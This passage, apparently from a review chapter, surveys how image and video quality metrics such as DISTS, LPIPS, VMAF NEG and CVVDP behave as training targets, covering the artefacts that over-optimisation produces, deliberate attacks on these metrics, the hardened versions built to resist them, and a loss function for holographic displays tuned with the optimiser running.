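DISTS and LPIPS led on three of the four tasks. The scores imply that people would prefer images from a network trained on DISTS to those from one trained on MAE about 95% of the time for blur removal, 81% for enlargement and 75% for compression. For noise removal, MS-SSIM and MAE came first. Ding and colleagues say this is because removing noise mostly requires separating it from the picture, which suits a metric that favours smooth images. The other three tasks require the network to fill in lost detail, which DISTS and LPIPS represent better.

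Six of the other metrics (VSI, FSIM, GMSD, NLPD, CW-SSIM and VIF) scored below MAE on all four tasks, although some of the gaps are small. MS-SSIM scored slightly above MAE each time, but never by a statistically significant margin. Since every network had already trained on MAE, further training on a metric like GMSD probably made the pictures worse while improving the GMSD score. That would be over-optimisation in the full sense, although nobody judged the pictures the networks produced before this second stage.

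Agreement with human ratings poorly predicted which metrics would work as optimisation targets. VSI had the highest agreement on TID2013 but lost to MAE on every task, while LPIPS had the second-lowest agreement and came second on three tasks. Across the ten metrics with a TID2013 figure, the rank correlation between that figure and the average of the four human scores is −0.16, too small to indicate a relationship with so few metrics.

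A different set of human judgements predicts somewhat better which metrics make good optimisation targets. On the forced choices collected for LPIPS, which include the output of neural networks, LPIPS and DISTS both agree with people 69% of the time, more than the other metrics do. LPIPS had an advantage because it was trained on part of that collection, but DISTS was not. VSI still agrees with people more often than MS-SSIM does (65% against 62%), although MS-SSIM was a much better target.

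The team that ran this comparison also invented DISTS, so its results call for some caution. But LPIPS, which came from a different group, did almost as well, and the two differed significantly only on enlargement. One member of the team, Eero Simoncelli, had also helped to design MS-SSIM, CW-SSIM and NLPD, and none of these came close to DISTS on the three tasks where it ranked first. The good result for LPIPS applies to ordinary training, since researchers who deliberately search for its errors can fool it.

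### Artefacts and the blind spots behind them

The networks' outputs had distinctive faults, and Ding and colleagues matched most of them to something in the metric's design.

Networks trained on FSIM, VSI and GMSD produced *ringing*, false ripples beside edges. All three metrics rely heavily on gradients and give little or no weight to other features such as local brightness. A network can therefore raise its score by adding ripples whose gradients resemble those of real detail.

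Image restoration trained on MAD produced white dots. When an image is badly damaged, MAD summarises it using simple statistics of its responses to filters of various sizes and angles. These statistics leave out more complex regularities found in real images, so an image with scattered white dots can have the right statistics and still look wrong.

*Excess contrast* appeared with VIF, which estimates how much of the original's information survives in the output. Unlike most of these metrics, VIF can score an output higher than the original, which is useful for judging image enhancement. But VIF normalises its score using statistics from the original alone, so stronger contrast in the output can raise the score without raising the divisor, and the network keeps adding contrast. Ding and colleagues suggest including the output's statistics in the normalisation, but did not test this.

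Some metrics also caused problems with brightness and colour. GMSD made some pictures too dark, as expected of a metric that ignores brightness. MS-SSIM and NLPD were designed for greyscale images, and applying them separately to the red, green and blue channels does not account for hue or saturation.

Blur, the most common fault, has a different cause. Suppose a pixel in the original was equally likely to be black (0) or white (100), and the damaged image gives no clue which. Guessing black has an expected squared error of 5,000, because half the time the guess is wrong by 100. A guess of grey (50) is always wrong by 50, so its expected squared error is 2,500. Under MAE, grey is as good a guess as black or white. A network trained on such metrics therefore tends towards an average of the possible pictures, which looks blurred. The metrics penalise blur, but they penalise misplaced sharp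 detail at least as much.

Networks trained on DISTS and LPIPS avoid much of this blur because both metrics reward realistic texture. In noise removal, however, these networks sometimes left noise in smooth areas, apparently because the metrics scored it as texture. This would help explain the two metrics' middling scores on that task.

Many of these artefacts do not occur in the standard collections of rated images, which mostly contain artificial noise, blur and compression. High agreement with ratings on those collections is therefore weak evidence of how a metric handles ringing or white dots. This is another case of extremal Goodhart, like the high-pitched sounds of the PESQetarian. Monitoring the training with a second metric would often not have helped. For each task, Ding and colleagues ranked the 11 networks by each metric and compared the rankings with people's. The rank correlation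 never exceeded 0.24 for FSIM, 0.16 for VSI or 0.13 for GMSD. For LPIPS it was between 0.71 and 0.86. DISTS did about as well on three tasks but reached only 0.35 on noise removal.

The researchers inferred these causes from the pictures and the formulas, so the evidence is weaker than for the flaw in PESQ's level alignment, where fixing the flaw removed the problem. The researchers also warn that a different network or training procedure could produce different artefacts.

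### Six versions of one metric

The 11 metrics differ in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of how well they predict ratings. *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test, which kept the formula of DISTS and changed only the network that supplies its feature maps. Five versions used networks already trained on large collections of images, with weights fitted to people's ratings as in DISTS. The sixth used VGG-16 with random values throughout, so it had learned nothing from images or people's ratings.

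Zhang, Wang and colleagues used each version to train SwinIR, a network that enlarges images by a factor of four. They scored SwinIR's images with four learned no-reference metrics (MANIQA, LIQE, DeQA-Score and VisualQuality-R1), converted each score to a scale from 1 to 100, and took the average. No people judged SwinIR's images. The agreement column gives the average rank correlation with people's ratings on four collections of images.

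| Network inside the metric | Agreement with ratings | Score of the enlarged images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 |
| VGG-16 with random values | 0.638 | 57.99 |

For comparison, training on MAE alone scored 51.98, and the original photographs scored 64.36. The best predictor of ratings was also the best target, but the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.2. The random version predicted ratings worst but was the second-best target, almost four points ahead of ResNet-50 and sixteen ahead of CLIP-ViT.

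The average agreement hides CLIP-ViT's poor result on one of the four collections, which consists of enlarged images, the kind that SwinIR produces. CLIP-ViT had the lowest agreement there (0.790), slightly below the random version (0.818), so ratings of enlarged images would have been a reason to avoid it. But they would have given no indication that the random version would beat ResNet-50, whose agreement was 0.866.

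All six metrics include the image's own pixels, as DISTS does, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe them as injective. Their scores still differ by 17 points, so a metric with only one perfect image is not necessarily a good target.

### Adding an adversarial loss

Many restoration systems combine a metric with an adversarial loss. This comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell restored images from real photographs. The restoration network then earns a better score when the discriminator mistakes its output for a photograph. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' full version, the training target to be minimised was

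0.01 × pixel error + 1 × metric + 0.005 × adversarial loss.

The two networks train in turn, as in MetricGAN, but here the discriminator learns from real photographs instead of another metric's scores. If the restoration network starts to produce a checkerboard pattern that the metric doesn't penalise, the discriminator can learn to identify restored images by that pattern and penalise the network for it. The discriminator doesn't compare the output with the original, so the metric still has to keep the output faithful to it.

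Adding the adversarial loss to the metric raised the scores of the five trained versions from between 42.0 and 59.4 to between 61.6 and 62.1. The random version's score fell from 57.99 to 55.71, so the adversarial loss did not make up for a metric with no training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues summarise the narrowing by the standard deviation of the six scores, which fell from 5.86 with the metric alone to 1.56 with the full target. This comparison overstates the effect of the adversarial loss, because adding only the pixel error reduced the standard deviation to 2.21, largely by raising the score for CLIP-ViT by almost 11 points. They also conclude that the link between agreement with ratings and usefulness is weakest when an adversarial loss is present. Yet with the full target, the order of the six metrics by score almost matches their order by agreement (a rank correlation of 0.89), although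 the scores of the five trained versions differ by less than two points.

A discriminator on its own is a poor quality metric. Ding and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.37 between a discriminator's output and people's ratings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built quality metrics from trained discriminators. With ResNet-50, starting from a discriminator gave an average rank correlation with ratings of 0.66, compared with 0.67 when starting from random weights and 0.81 when starting from a network trained to classify photographs. A discriminator seems to be useful in training because it is constantly updated, so it only has to recognise the faults that the restoration network is producing at the time.

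Ding and colleagues also tried the combination on DeblurGAN-v2, an existing system for removing blur. They replaced its pixel error and VGG-based target with DISTS and kept an adversarial loss. The average DISTS distance fell from 0.22 to 0.18, as one would expect after training on DISTS, and two example pictures had sharper edges. Ding and colleagues did not ask viewers to compare the two versions.

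### How far the 2025 scores can be trusted

The four metrics that scored the enlarged images are themselves learned proxies, and their scores do not seem to reflect some visible faults. The researchers saw checkerboard patterns in the images from the random version of VGG-16, but DeQA-Score gave those images 64.05, less than a point below the original photographs (64.96). When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on the metric and the pixel error together, LIQE scored the CLIP-ViT version highest of the six and MANIQA scored it lowest. LIQE also rated several of the versions trained with an adversarial loss above the original photographs.

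These errors affect some findings more than others. CLIP-ViT's poor result is probably real, because it scored far behind the rest on three of the four metrics and the researchers saw false streaks in its fine textures. The random version leads ResNet-50 on all four metrics, but this finding is less certain because all four may have failed to detect the same checkerboard patterns.

The apparent benefit of the adversarial loss needs the most caution, because no-reference metrics and an adversarial loss both reward images that merely look good, so convincing but invented detail could raise the scores. The five trained versions scored almost equally, but this does not prove that their images looked equally good. The researchers found only minor differences in some examples, but in others they still saw more banding with CLIP-ViT and the Swin Transformer than with the other trained networks.

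The broader claim that a metric that predicts ratings well is not necessarily a good training target does not depend on these scores. Ding and colleagues had already shown this with human viewers for VSI, FSIM and GMSD. The 2025 experiment suggests that the mismatch persists when the formula stays the same, but it used only one restoration network and one task, and people would have to judge the images to confirm it.

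## Video and image metrics exploited on purpose, and the hardened versions

Training led the restoration networks to exploit flaws in their metrics, though nobody intended it. Companies may look for such flaws deliberately to rank their products higher in published comparisons, and researchers attack metrics to find their weak points. Metric designers have responded with hardened versions.

### VMAF and the motive to raise it

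VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) is a full-reference metric for video that Netflix developed with the University of Southern California. It calculates several hand-built features, including a measure of lost detail, measures of change over time, and VIF. A regression model fitted to viewers' mean opinion scores combines these features into one score, which is about 100 for a video compared with itself. The metric is grounded in people through both its features, which are modelled on vision, and the ratings used to fit it.

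VMAF agrees well with viewers, and engineers often use it to compare codecs, the programs that compress video, typically by measuring how little data each needs to reach a given score. A codec maker can reduce that amount by compressing more efficiently, but also by sharpening the picture first. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021) cites the developers of the encoder libaom, who added an option for raising VMAF. Better compression decisions alone saved 4.69% of the data at the same score, while preprocessing the video saved 37.91%. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) notes that the leaders by VMAF in a 2021 codec comparison were not the viewers' favourites.

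In 2020 Netflix released VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), which is meant to exclude the benefit of preprocessing. Its developers recommend NEG for comparing codecs and ordinary VMAF for judging compression and enhancement together. Despite this advice, *Evaluation of Hardware-based Video Encoders on Modern GPUs for UHD Live-Streaming* (2025) used ordinary VMAF to compare encoders. *Performance Analysis of Hardware-Accelerated 10-Bit 4:2:2 Encoding with Split-Frame Encoding* (2026) used NEG as a secondary measure.

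### Higher scores without better video

Siniukov and colleagues applied ordinary picture adjustments, such as sharpening and contrast changes, to 618 videos, using an automatic search to choose the settings that raised VMAF most. The most effective method increased contrast separately in each part of the picture. It raised the score by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%, so one altered video scored about three times as high as a perfect copy of the original would have. The gains remained after compression with a standard encoder. VIF probably accounts for part of the increase, since the restoration network trained on it also produced excess contrast.

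For six of the videos, 114 people compared the original and five altered versions in pairs. The alterations had raised VMAF by 46% on average, but viewers chose the original in 58.3% of the comparisons that included it. Siniukov and colleagues conclude that most altered versions were visually indistinguishable from the original. However, a nearly even split could also mean that viewers liked some alterations and disliked others, and their preferences did vary by method. A tone-mapping method, which redistributes light and dark across the picture, ranked first, ahead of the original, and sharpening combined with a brightness adjustment ranked last.

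Tone mapping succeeded partly because viewers were asked to pick the better-looking picture rather than the one closer to the original. People may prefer an attractive picture to a faithful one, so Siniukov and colleagues recommend using a full-reference metric alongside viewing tests.

VMAF NEG was harder to raise. Combining sharpening with brightness adjustment increased it by 5.93% on average and 23.6% at most, with gains above 5% on 15 of 22 videos. Nobody showed these versions to viewers, although the same combination had come last in the test with ordinary VMAF.

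### Image codecs trained on VMAF NEG

The preprocessing methods had only a few adjustable settings, whereas a neural network has many thousands or millions. *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* (Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues, 2026) studied codecs made of two such networks, an encoder that compresses an image and a decoder that reconstructs it. VMAF NEG looked like a promising training target because, in an earlier study, it had agreed with viewers better than other metrics on images from JPEG AI, a compression standard based on neural networks. Software that makes VMAF NEG differentiable also allowed the codecs to be trained on it directly, without an imitator network.

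Fingscheidt and colleagues started with three codecs trained on squared error. They trained either the encoder or the decoder further on VMAF NEG, leaving the other unchanged and keeping the average file size within 1% of the starting codec's. The table also gives PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which expresses squared error on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 10 dB means ten times the squared error.

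| Codec | Part trained on VMAF NEG | VMAF NEG (brightness channel) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020 | None | 79.78 | 31.55 |
| Cheng2020 | Encoder | 82.83 | 29.22 |
| Cheng2020 | Decoder | 85.10 | 13.86 |
| Mbt2018 | None | 78.75 | 31.68 |
| Mbt2018 | Encoder | 82.48 | 29.94 |
| Mbt2018 | Decoder | 82.03 | 20.91 |
| TCM | None | 87.23 | 35.20 |
| TCM | Encoder | 89.37 | 31.91 |
| TCM | Decoder | 89.88 | 13.61 |

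VMAF NEG rose every time, but training the decoder also increased the squared error about twelvefold for Mbt2018, sixtyfold for Cheng2020 and more than a hundredfold for TCM. The images were visibly damaged too, with horizontal lines and ringing from Cheng2020 and checkerboard patterns from the other two codecs.

Retraining the decoder probably did more harm because the decoder produces the final pixels, while a retrained encoder's output still passes through the original decoder. When the blocks of a decoder were trained one at a time, the last few caused the largest falls in PSNR, which supports this explanation. The final block of Cheng2020 has only about 10,000 parameters, yet training it alone lowered PSNR to 23.49 dB and raised VMAF NEG by two points.

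The remedy that Fingscheidt and colleagues propose is a mixed target. Training minimises

file size + λ × [α × squared error + β × (1 − MS-SSIM) + γ × (100 − VMAF NEG)],

where λ sets the balance between size and quality. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1, and fixed scaling factors, omitted here, give the three error terms a similar size. Even a small weight on the older metrics prevented the collapse. With 80% on VMAF NEG and 10% on each of the others, training the Cheng2020 decoder gave a PSNR of 31.09 dB instead of 13.86.

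The researchers chose the best mixture by ranking eight settings on PSNR, MS-SSIM and VMAF NEG for each codec and adding up the ranks. The best mixture for encoders was 20% squared error and 40% each of the other two. For decoders it was 80% squared error and 10% each of the others. Both had lower, and so better, totals than squared error alone (29 against 39 for encoders and 25 against 31 for decoders).

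This check is partly circular, because it uses the same three metrics as the training target. The decoder result also depends heavily on one odd figure. For Cheng2020, the winning mixture scores higher on VMAF NEG than mixtures that give it two to eight times as much weight, while for the other codecs the score rises steadily with the weight. If Cheng2020 followed the same pattern, the winner would tie with two other mixtures on 29.

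The researchers judged sample images themselves, without a panel of viewers. They preferred the winning encoder setting but found no decoder mixture better than the rest. The evidence that adding VMAF NEG produces better-looking images than squared error alone is therefore weak, though there is good evidence that mixing targets prevents severe damage.

### Changes too small to see

The images in the codec experiment changed visibly, but metrics can also fail when an image hardly changes. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used the forced-choice judgements that LPIPS was trained and tested on. They kept 12,227 cases in which everyone had agreed which of two distorted images was closer to the original. They then slightly altered the image that the metric ranked closer until the metric ranked the other one closer.

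The table covers two types of attack. One makes tiny changes to many pixels, guided by the metric's gradients. The other changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's scores. Both attack columns count only cases where the metric agreed with people before the attack.

| Metric | Agreement with people before the attack | Overturned by tiny changes to many pixels | Overturned by changing one pixel |
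|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

SSIM is the single-scale predecessor of MS-SSIM, WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network, and AlexNet is an older image-recognition network that can replace VGG in LPIPS.

The metrics that agreed best with human judgement were generally the easiest to fool when the attack changed a single pixel, but there was almost no such pattern when it changed many pixels. The rank correlation between agreement and the share of cases overturned was 0.83 for the single-pixel attack and 0.09 for the other. Six metrics are too few for a firm conclusion, but a single test can mislead, as DISTS shows. It resisted one attack best and did badly against the other.

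Ghildyal and Liu also took 2,726 images altered to fool LPIPS with AlexNet and tried them on 18 metrics, an attack that needs no access to those metrics. When they combined slight displacements of pixels with small changes in pixel values, the rank correlation between a metric's agreement with people and its vulnerability was 0.52. This is probably partly because several of the accurate metrics work much like LPIPS. ST-LPIPS, a version redesigned to tolerate small shifts, was a clear exception, which shows that a metric can be both accurate and resistant. It agreed with people in 91% of cases, and the altered images overturned only 13% of those.

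Ghildyal and Liu judged whether the changes were visible by their own inspection and by the small average size of the changes, without testing viewers. This is convincing for the many-pixel attack, in which the average pixel difference was below 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. It is less convincing for the single-pixel attack, because the images were only 64 pixels wide and one pixel of the wrong colour might be noticeable.

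### Two ways to harden LPIPS

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, made LPIPS harder to fool by averaging it over random transformations. Each time, E-LPIPS applies the same random combination of changes to both images. It may shift them, mirror them, shrink them, swap their colour channels or darken them. It then calculates the LPIPS distance. In symbols, the new distance between images x and y is

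d(x, y) = E[LPIPS(T(x), T(y))],

where T is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. An alteration that exploits a blind spot at one position or brightness will often fail at another.

The designers also changed the network by including the image's own pixels in the comparison, switching off 1% of the network's units at random, and replacing max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small area, so the weaker responses can change without affecting the result. DISTS also avoids max pooling, which may help explain its resistance to the many-pixel attack.

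To test E-LPIPS, Kettunen and colleagues altered an image as much as possible while keeping its distance from the original, as measured by the metric under attack, no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. With LPIPS using VGG, the altered image was about 16 times as far from the original in pixel values as the noisy copy was. With E-LPIPS it was 3 times as far, even though the attack accounted for the random transformations E-LPIPS uses.

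E-LPIPS, a hardened version of LPIPS with VGG, predicted people's choices with 69.16% accuracy, compared with 68.65% for the original. Hardening therefore did not reduce its agreement with people. The most accurate unhardened version, LPIPS with SqueezeNet, scored 70.07%, and individual people averaged 73.9%. The main drawback of E-LPIPS is computing time, because a precise score requires averaging at least 300 evaluations.

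*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) used adversarial training instead. Each training step alters an image, within a size limit, to make the metric's prediction as wrong as possible. It then adjusts the metric's weights so that the prediction for the altered image matches the choice people made for the unaltered one. Language-model developers have tried a similar method on reward models.

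Adversarial training lowered agreement with people on unaltered images only from 69.8% to 69.2%, averaged over six kinds of distortion. Nearly all of the loss came from traditional distortions such as noise and blur, where agreement fell from 74.6% to 70.9%. When an attack altered both images in a pair, agreement dropped to 58.7% for plain LPIPS and 62.5% for R-LPIPS. Random guessing would score about 50%. Adversarial training recovered about a third of the agreement that plain LPIPS lost under attack.

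Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt that averaging over transformations gives lasting protection, because similar defences for image classifiers have been broken. Kettunen and colleagues had already tested E-LPIPS with the technique that broke those defences. They argue that LPIPS is harder to attack than a classifier because its distance depends on responses throughout the network, not just on the final output. But in Ghildyal and Liu's transfer test, E-LPIPS was less resistant than plain LPIPS with VGG to slight displacements of pixels, which overturned its judgement in 21% of cases, compared with 6% for LPIPS. When the pixel changes were added, E-LPIPS was the more resistant of the two, with 33% of its judgements overturned compared with 43%.

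### Metrics that need no original

No-reference metrics might be easier to manipulate, because they have no original to compare with. Antsiferova and colleagues tested 15 of them against nine attacks designed to raise their scores. Every metric was vulnerable, but some were much more so than others. When scores were rescaled so that unaltered images ranged from 0 to 1, the attacks raised MANIQA scores by an average of 0.10 and FPR scores by an average of 2.59.

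Metrics that agreed closely with viewers were not always resistant to exploitation. MDTVSFA, a video metric, agreed best with people's ratings in a separate benchmark, and it was the only one of the 15 that combined high agreement with good overall stability. It ranked seventh by average gain (0.28) and third on a measure that compares each change in score with the largest change possible.

MDTVSFA uses the same type of network as its predecessor, VSFA. VSFA learned from ratings of about 1,000 videos in a single collection, while MDTVSFA learned from four collections and has an added component that reconciles their rating scales. VSFA's average gain was 0.90, more than three times MDTVSFA's. Learning from a broader set of human ratings may have made MDTVSFA harder to fool, but it is not enough by itself, since FPR also learned from four collections and was the easiest metric to fool.

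The ranking of the metrics also depends on the attack. MANIQA was the most resistant to a fixed pattern optimised to raise its score on any image, but CLIP-IQA did better against most attacks that altered each image individually in many small steps. Antsiferova and colleagues did not measure how good the altered images looked to people, so their benchmark measures how easily scores move, but not exactly how far they depart from perceived quality.

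### What the defences achieve

*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud et al., 2024) compared 25 defences for no-reference metrics against 14 attacks. The simplest defences clean or transform the image before scoring it. The table shows some examples, with the average rank correlation between the metrics' scores and people's ratings. In the last column, the attacker knew about the defence and could work around it.

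| Defence | Unaltered images | Attacked images | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Mirror the image | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Add random noise | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Differentiable JPEG compression | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Clean with a diffusion model | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Mirroring works well unless the attacker expects it, in which case it fails. Compression is much more robust and only slightly reduces agreement on ordinary images. Cleaning with a diffusion model is fairly stable, but it reduces agreement on unaltered images more than the other defences in the table do.

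These defences are *empirical*, meaning that only test results support them. *Certified* defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Most of them add random noise to many copies of an image, score every copy, and take the median or the most common result. The guarantee is a known limit on how far this result can shift when someone alters the image, and it holds only for changes below a fixed size. The best certified methods reached a correlation of 0.76 on attacked images, but the researchers tried each attack on only ten images. The methods are also slow, and some report one of twelve quality bands instead of an exact score.

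Adversarial training is harder for quality metrics than for classifiers. An altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but its quality may have dropped slightly, and nobody has rated the altered version. The benchmark's adversarial training therefore lowered each altered image's rating according to SSIM or LPIPS, and SSIM worked better. None of the 25 defences worked in every situation.

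Later approaches include certified smoothing inside the network (*FS-IQA*, 2025) and more resistant network designs (*Robustness as Architecture*, 2025). *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) avoids assigning new ratings. Its training leaves some images unaltered as anchors and requires each altered image to keep its place between them.

Suppose an image rated 6 out of 10 lies between anchors rated 5.75 and 6.25. If the metric scores each anchor to within 0.1 of its rating, and scores the altered image at most 0.1 above the upper anchor, the altered image can score at most 6.45. By the same reasoning, it can score no lower than 5.55. These limits hold only if the altered image's score stays nearly in order relative to the anchors' scores, which training encourages but cannot guarantee for a new attack.

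BiRQA is a full-reference metric, and its designers report that it agrees with human ratings at least as well as earlier metrics on five datasets. Under attacks not used in training, the correlation with ratings on one dataset rose from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. The improvement over earlier defences was much smaller, at most 0.05.

### Tiny changes and long training

All of these robustness tests limit how much an attack may change an image, usually so that its quality stays about the same. Training has no such limit, so a network can move its output far from the original, and the metric then has to rank images with obvious and unfamiliar faults.

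Metrics' results under attack do not match well with their results as training targets. The many-pixel attack overturned LPIPS with VGG in 88% of cases and DISTS in 21%, yet restoration networks trained on the two metrics produced images that viewers liked almost equally. Plain pixel difference resisted that attack nearly as well as DISTS, but training on squared error causes blur.

One likely reason is that an attacker can adjust every pixel of a single image, while a restoration network must use the same parameters for all images. The network may therefore be unable to exploit many of the blind spots in LPIPS. Fixed patterns that raise a metric's score on any image are a more realistic danger, because a network could learn to add such a pattern to every image it produces. In the benchmark of 15 metrics, these patterns were less effective than attacks tailored to each image.

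Kettunen and colleagues found their metric, E-LPIPS, about five times as resistant to direct attack as LPIPS. They also used each metric to train networks to remove noise and enlarge images. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results, but the differences were small, and the researchers judged them by other metrics and their own inspection. The clearest benefit was that some network designs occasionally got stuck producing strange results with LPIPS but never with E-LPIPS.

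VMAF NEG is a version of VMAF that its designers hardened against known forms of enhancement. Deliberate preprocessing raised its score by only about 6% on average. Training the Cheng2020 decoder raised the score by a similar amount, from 79.78 to 85.10, but ruined the images.

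## A loss function for holographic displays, tuned with the optimiser running

Developers can tune a metric on the images they get by optimising for it, instead of hardening it against known tricks as Netflix did with VMAF NEG. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HoOPOE* for holographic displays, which researchers are developing for virtual and augmented reality headsets. They found that a detailed model of human vision failed when they optimised holograms on it directly, but worked when they used it only to score finished ones.

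### How a computer makes a hologram

A holographic display reproduces the light that a real scene would send to the eye, so the viewer can focus on near and far objects. Its main part is a spatial light modulator, a panel whose pixels each delay laser light by an adjustable amount. The delayed waves interfere to form the picture. No single pixel on the panel corresponds to a point in the picture, so a computer has to search for delays that produce the intended image.

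Yang, Kadis and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptually motivated loss functions for computer generated holographic displays*, describe how to do this by gradient descent.

1. The computer simulates how the light would travel with the current delays, and what picture it would form.
2. A loss function, meaning a score that the search tries to lower, measures how far this picture is from the target. Any full-reference metric with usable gradients will do.
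3. The computer uses the gradients of the loss to shift every delay a little in the direction that lowers it.

Yang and colleagues repeated these steps 1,000 times for each hologram.

The picture always contains some speckle, a grainy pattern that appears because laser waves reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. More frames per second or more pixels would reduce it, but they use more power and computing time. With fixed hardware, the search can move much of the error around but not remove it, and the loss function determines where it goes. Suppose a loss gives squared errors in coarse brightness a weight of 1 and squared errors in fine colour detail a weight of 0.1. A colour error of 3 then adds 0.9 to the loss and a brightness error of 1 adds 1, so minimising the loss favours the larger colour error. This is a good trade if viewers hardly notice fine colour detail.

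Yang and colleagues compared 12 loss functions on greyscale photographs, using a real holographic display and a camera. Twenty people made 13,200 choices between pairs of results. MS-SSIM came first, while SSIM and NLPD did no better than squared error. LPIPS and DISTS had led on three of the four tasks in Ding and colleagues' comparison, but optimising for them here covered the pictures with false textures. They predicted viewers' preferences poorly, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.43, compared with 0.83 for squared error. Yang and colleagues suggest that the usual collections of rated images contain artificial distortions that differ from the faults of holograms.

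### Optimising holograms directly on CVVDP

CVVDP, which Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ColorVideoVDP*, models vision in much more detail than those metrics. It compares a video or image with the original in five steps.

1. It converts pixel values into the light that a particular display would emit, and allows for the viewing distance.
2. It separates lightness from two colour channels, red–green and violet–yellow. For video, it also separates steady lightness from flicker.
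3. It splits each channel into bands, from coarse to fine detail, and multiplies the contrast in each band by the eye's sensitivity to it.
4. It calculates the difference between the two images in each band, and reduces it where strong texture would hide the error. Vision scientists call this hiding effect *masking*. In simplified form, the result is |test − original|^p / (1 + masking), where p is about 2.3.
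5. It combines these differences into a penalty and subtracts the penalty from 10.

The score is in just-objectionable-difference (JOD) units. If one image scores 1 JOD higher than another, 75% of people should prefer it.

CVVDP is grounded in human data in two ways. Its model of sensitivity fits 19 sets of laboratory measurements, and Mantiuk and colleagues fitted most of the other parameters to people's judgements of distorted videos and images. These included 336 videos with typical display faults and more than 4,000 images. CVVDP predicted people's judgements better than any other metric they tested, with VMAF second.

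Chen and colleagues nevertheless got poor holograms when they used CVVDP as the loss function. In one example, CVVDP scored the image optimised on it more than 1 JOD above an image optimised on HoOPOE, although the HoOPOE image looks better. CVVDP thus predicted that more than three-quarters of viewers would choose the worse image. The researchers compared the images themselves, without a panel of viewers. One of them, Alexandre Chapiro, had helped design CVVDP, so the team had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

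The images were bad because CVVDP scored them too highly, not because the search got stuck. Mantiuk and colleagues had warned that optimisation on CVVDP converges less well when the starting image is noisy or far from the original, but Chen and colleagues found that searches from different starting points reached different solutions with similarly good scores. This fits extremal Goodhart, since the people whose judgements shaped CVVDP had never rated images like the ones these searches produced.

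*LowPowAR* (2026) reports the same problem in augmented-reality tone mapping, which adjusts an image's brightness and contrast to suit the display. To address it, the method keeps updating the reference image during training, so that CVVDP only compares images that differ slightly.

### Tuning the weights with finished holograms

HoOPOE is much simpler than CVVDP. It converts the hologram's picture and the target into CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences. CIELAB has one channel for lightness and two for colour. HoOPOE splits each channel into four bands by fineness of detail, and each of those into three bands by speed of change over time. The loss is the sum, over all 36 bands, of

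colour-and-detail weight × time weight × mean squared error in the band.

Only 15 weights need to be set, 12 for the combinations of colour and detail and three for time. Chen and colleagues chose squared error because it gives smooth gradients.

To set the 12 weights, they ran an outer search around the usual search for delays.

1. A search program proposes 12 weights.
2. The computer optimises a hologram from beginning to end, using the loss with those weights. The targets come from a set of five photographs.
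3. CVVDP scores the finished result.
4. The program uses the scores so far to propose new weights.

Chen and colleagues ran 1,300 trials, in which the program also tuned two settings that control step size in the inner search. They say tuning takes about six hours and that each hardware setup needs it only once.

Using human participants instead of CVVDP in step 3 would have tied the weights directly to human judgement, but Chen and colleagues estimated that this would take 200 hours per participant and ruled it out.

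The researchers did use people to choose the three time weights. They spread 50 combinations across the possible range, made holograms with each, and had people pick a winner in a knockout tournament, which needs only 49 contests for 50 entries. With 12 weights, 50 combinations would cover far less of the range. If each weight could take ten values, three weights would have 1,000 combinations and 12 would have a trillion. In a pilot study, several judges ended up with the same time weights.

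### Why CVVDP worked over 12 weights

When the computer optimises a hologram directly on CVVDP, it can adjust about two million delays for each laser colour. *Advances in computer-generated holography for targeted neuronal modulation*, a review of hologram methods, also describes a search with as many dimensions as the modulator has pixels. With that much freedom, the computer can produce whatever pattern CVVDP overrates.

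The outer search has much less freedom. Each candidate hologram comes from minimising a weighted squared error, so it is always optimised to match the target. Changing the weights only changes which errors remain. Chen and colleagues argue more briefly that the search is less likely to reach images that CVVDP scores wrongly because it adjusts 12 parameters instead of millions of pixels. Mantiuk and colleagues had also found that CVVDP was easier to optimise in problems with few parameters, such as choosing video encoder settings.

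The two searches differed in how they used CVVDP as well as in their number of parameters. The direct search followed CVVDP's gradients at every step, while the outer search used only the scores of finished holograms. Chen and colleagues did not test these two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

Having few parameters does not always prevent over-optimisation, either. Siniukov and colleagues raised VMAF with only a handful of picture settings, because adjustments like contrast directly exploited a weakness of the metric. HoOPOE's weights are probably safer because they cannot add contrast to a picture that already matches its target. They can still do some harm when the match is imperfect, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that badly tuned weights could blur the picture or exaggerate its edges. The outer search would avoid such faults only if CVVDP penalised them.

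### What viewers preferred

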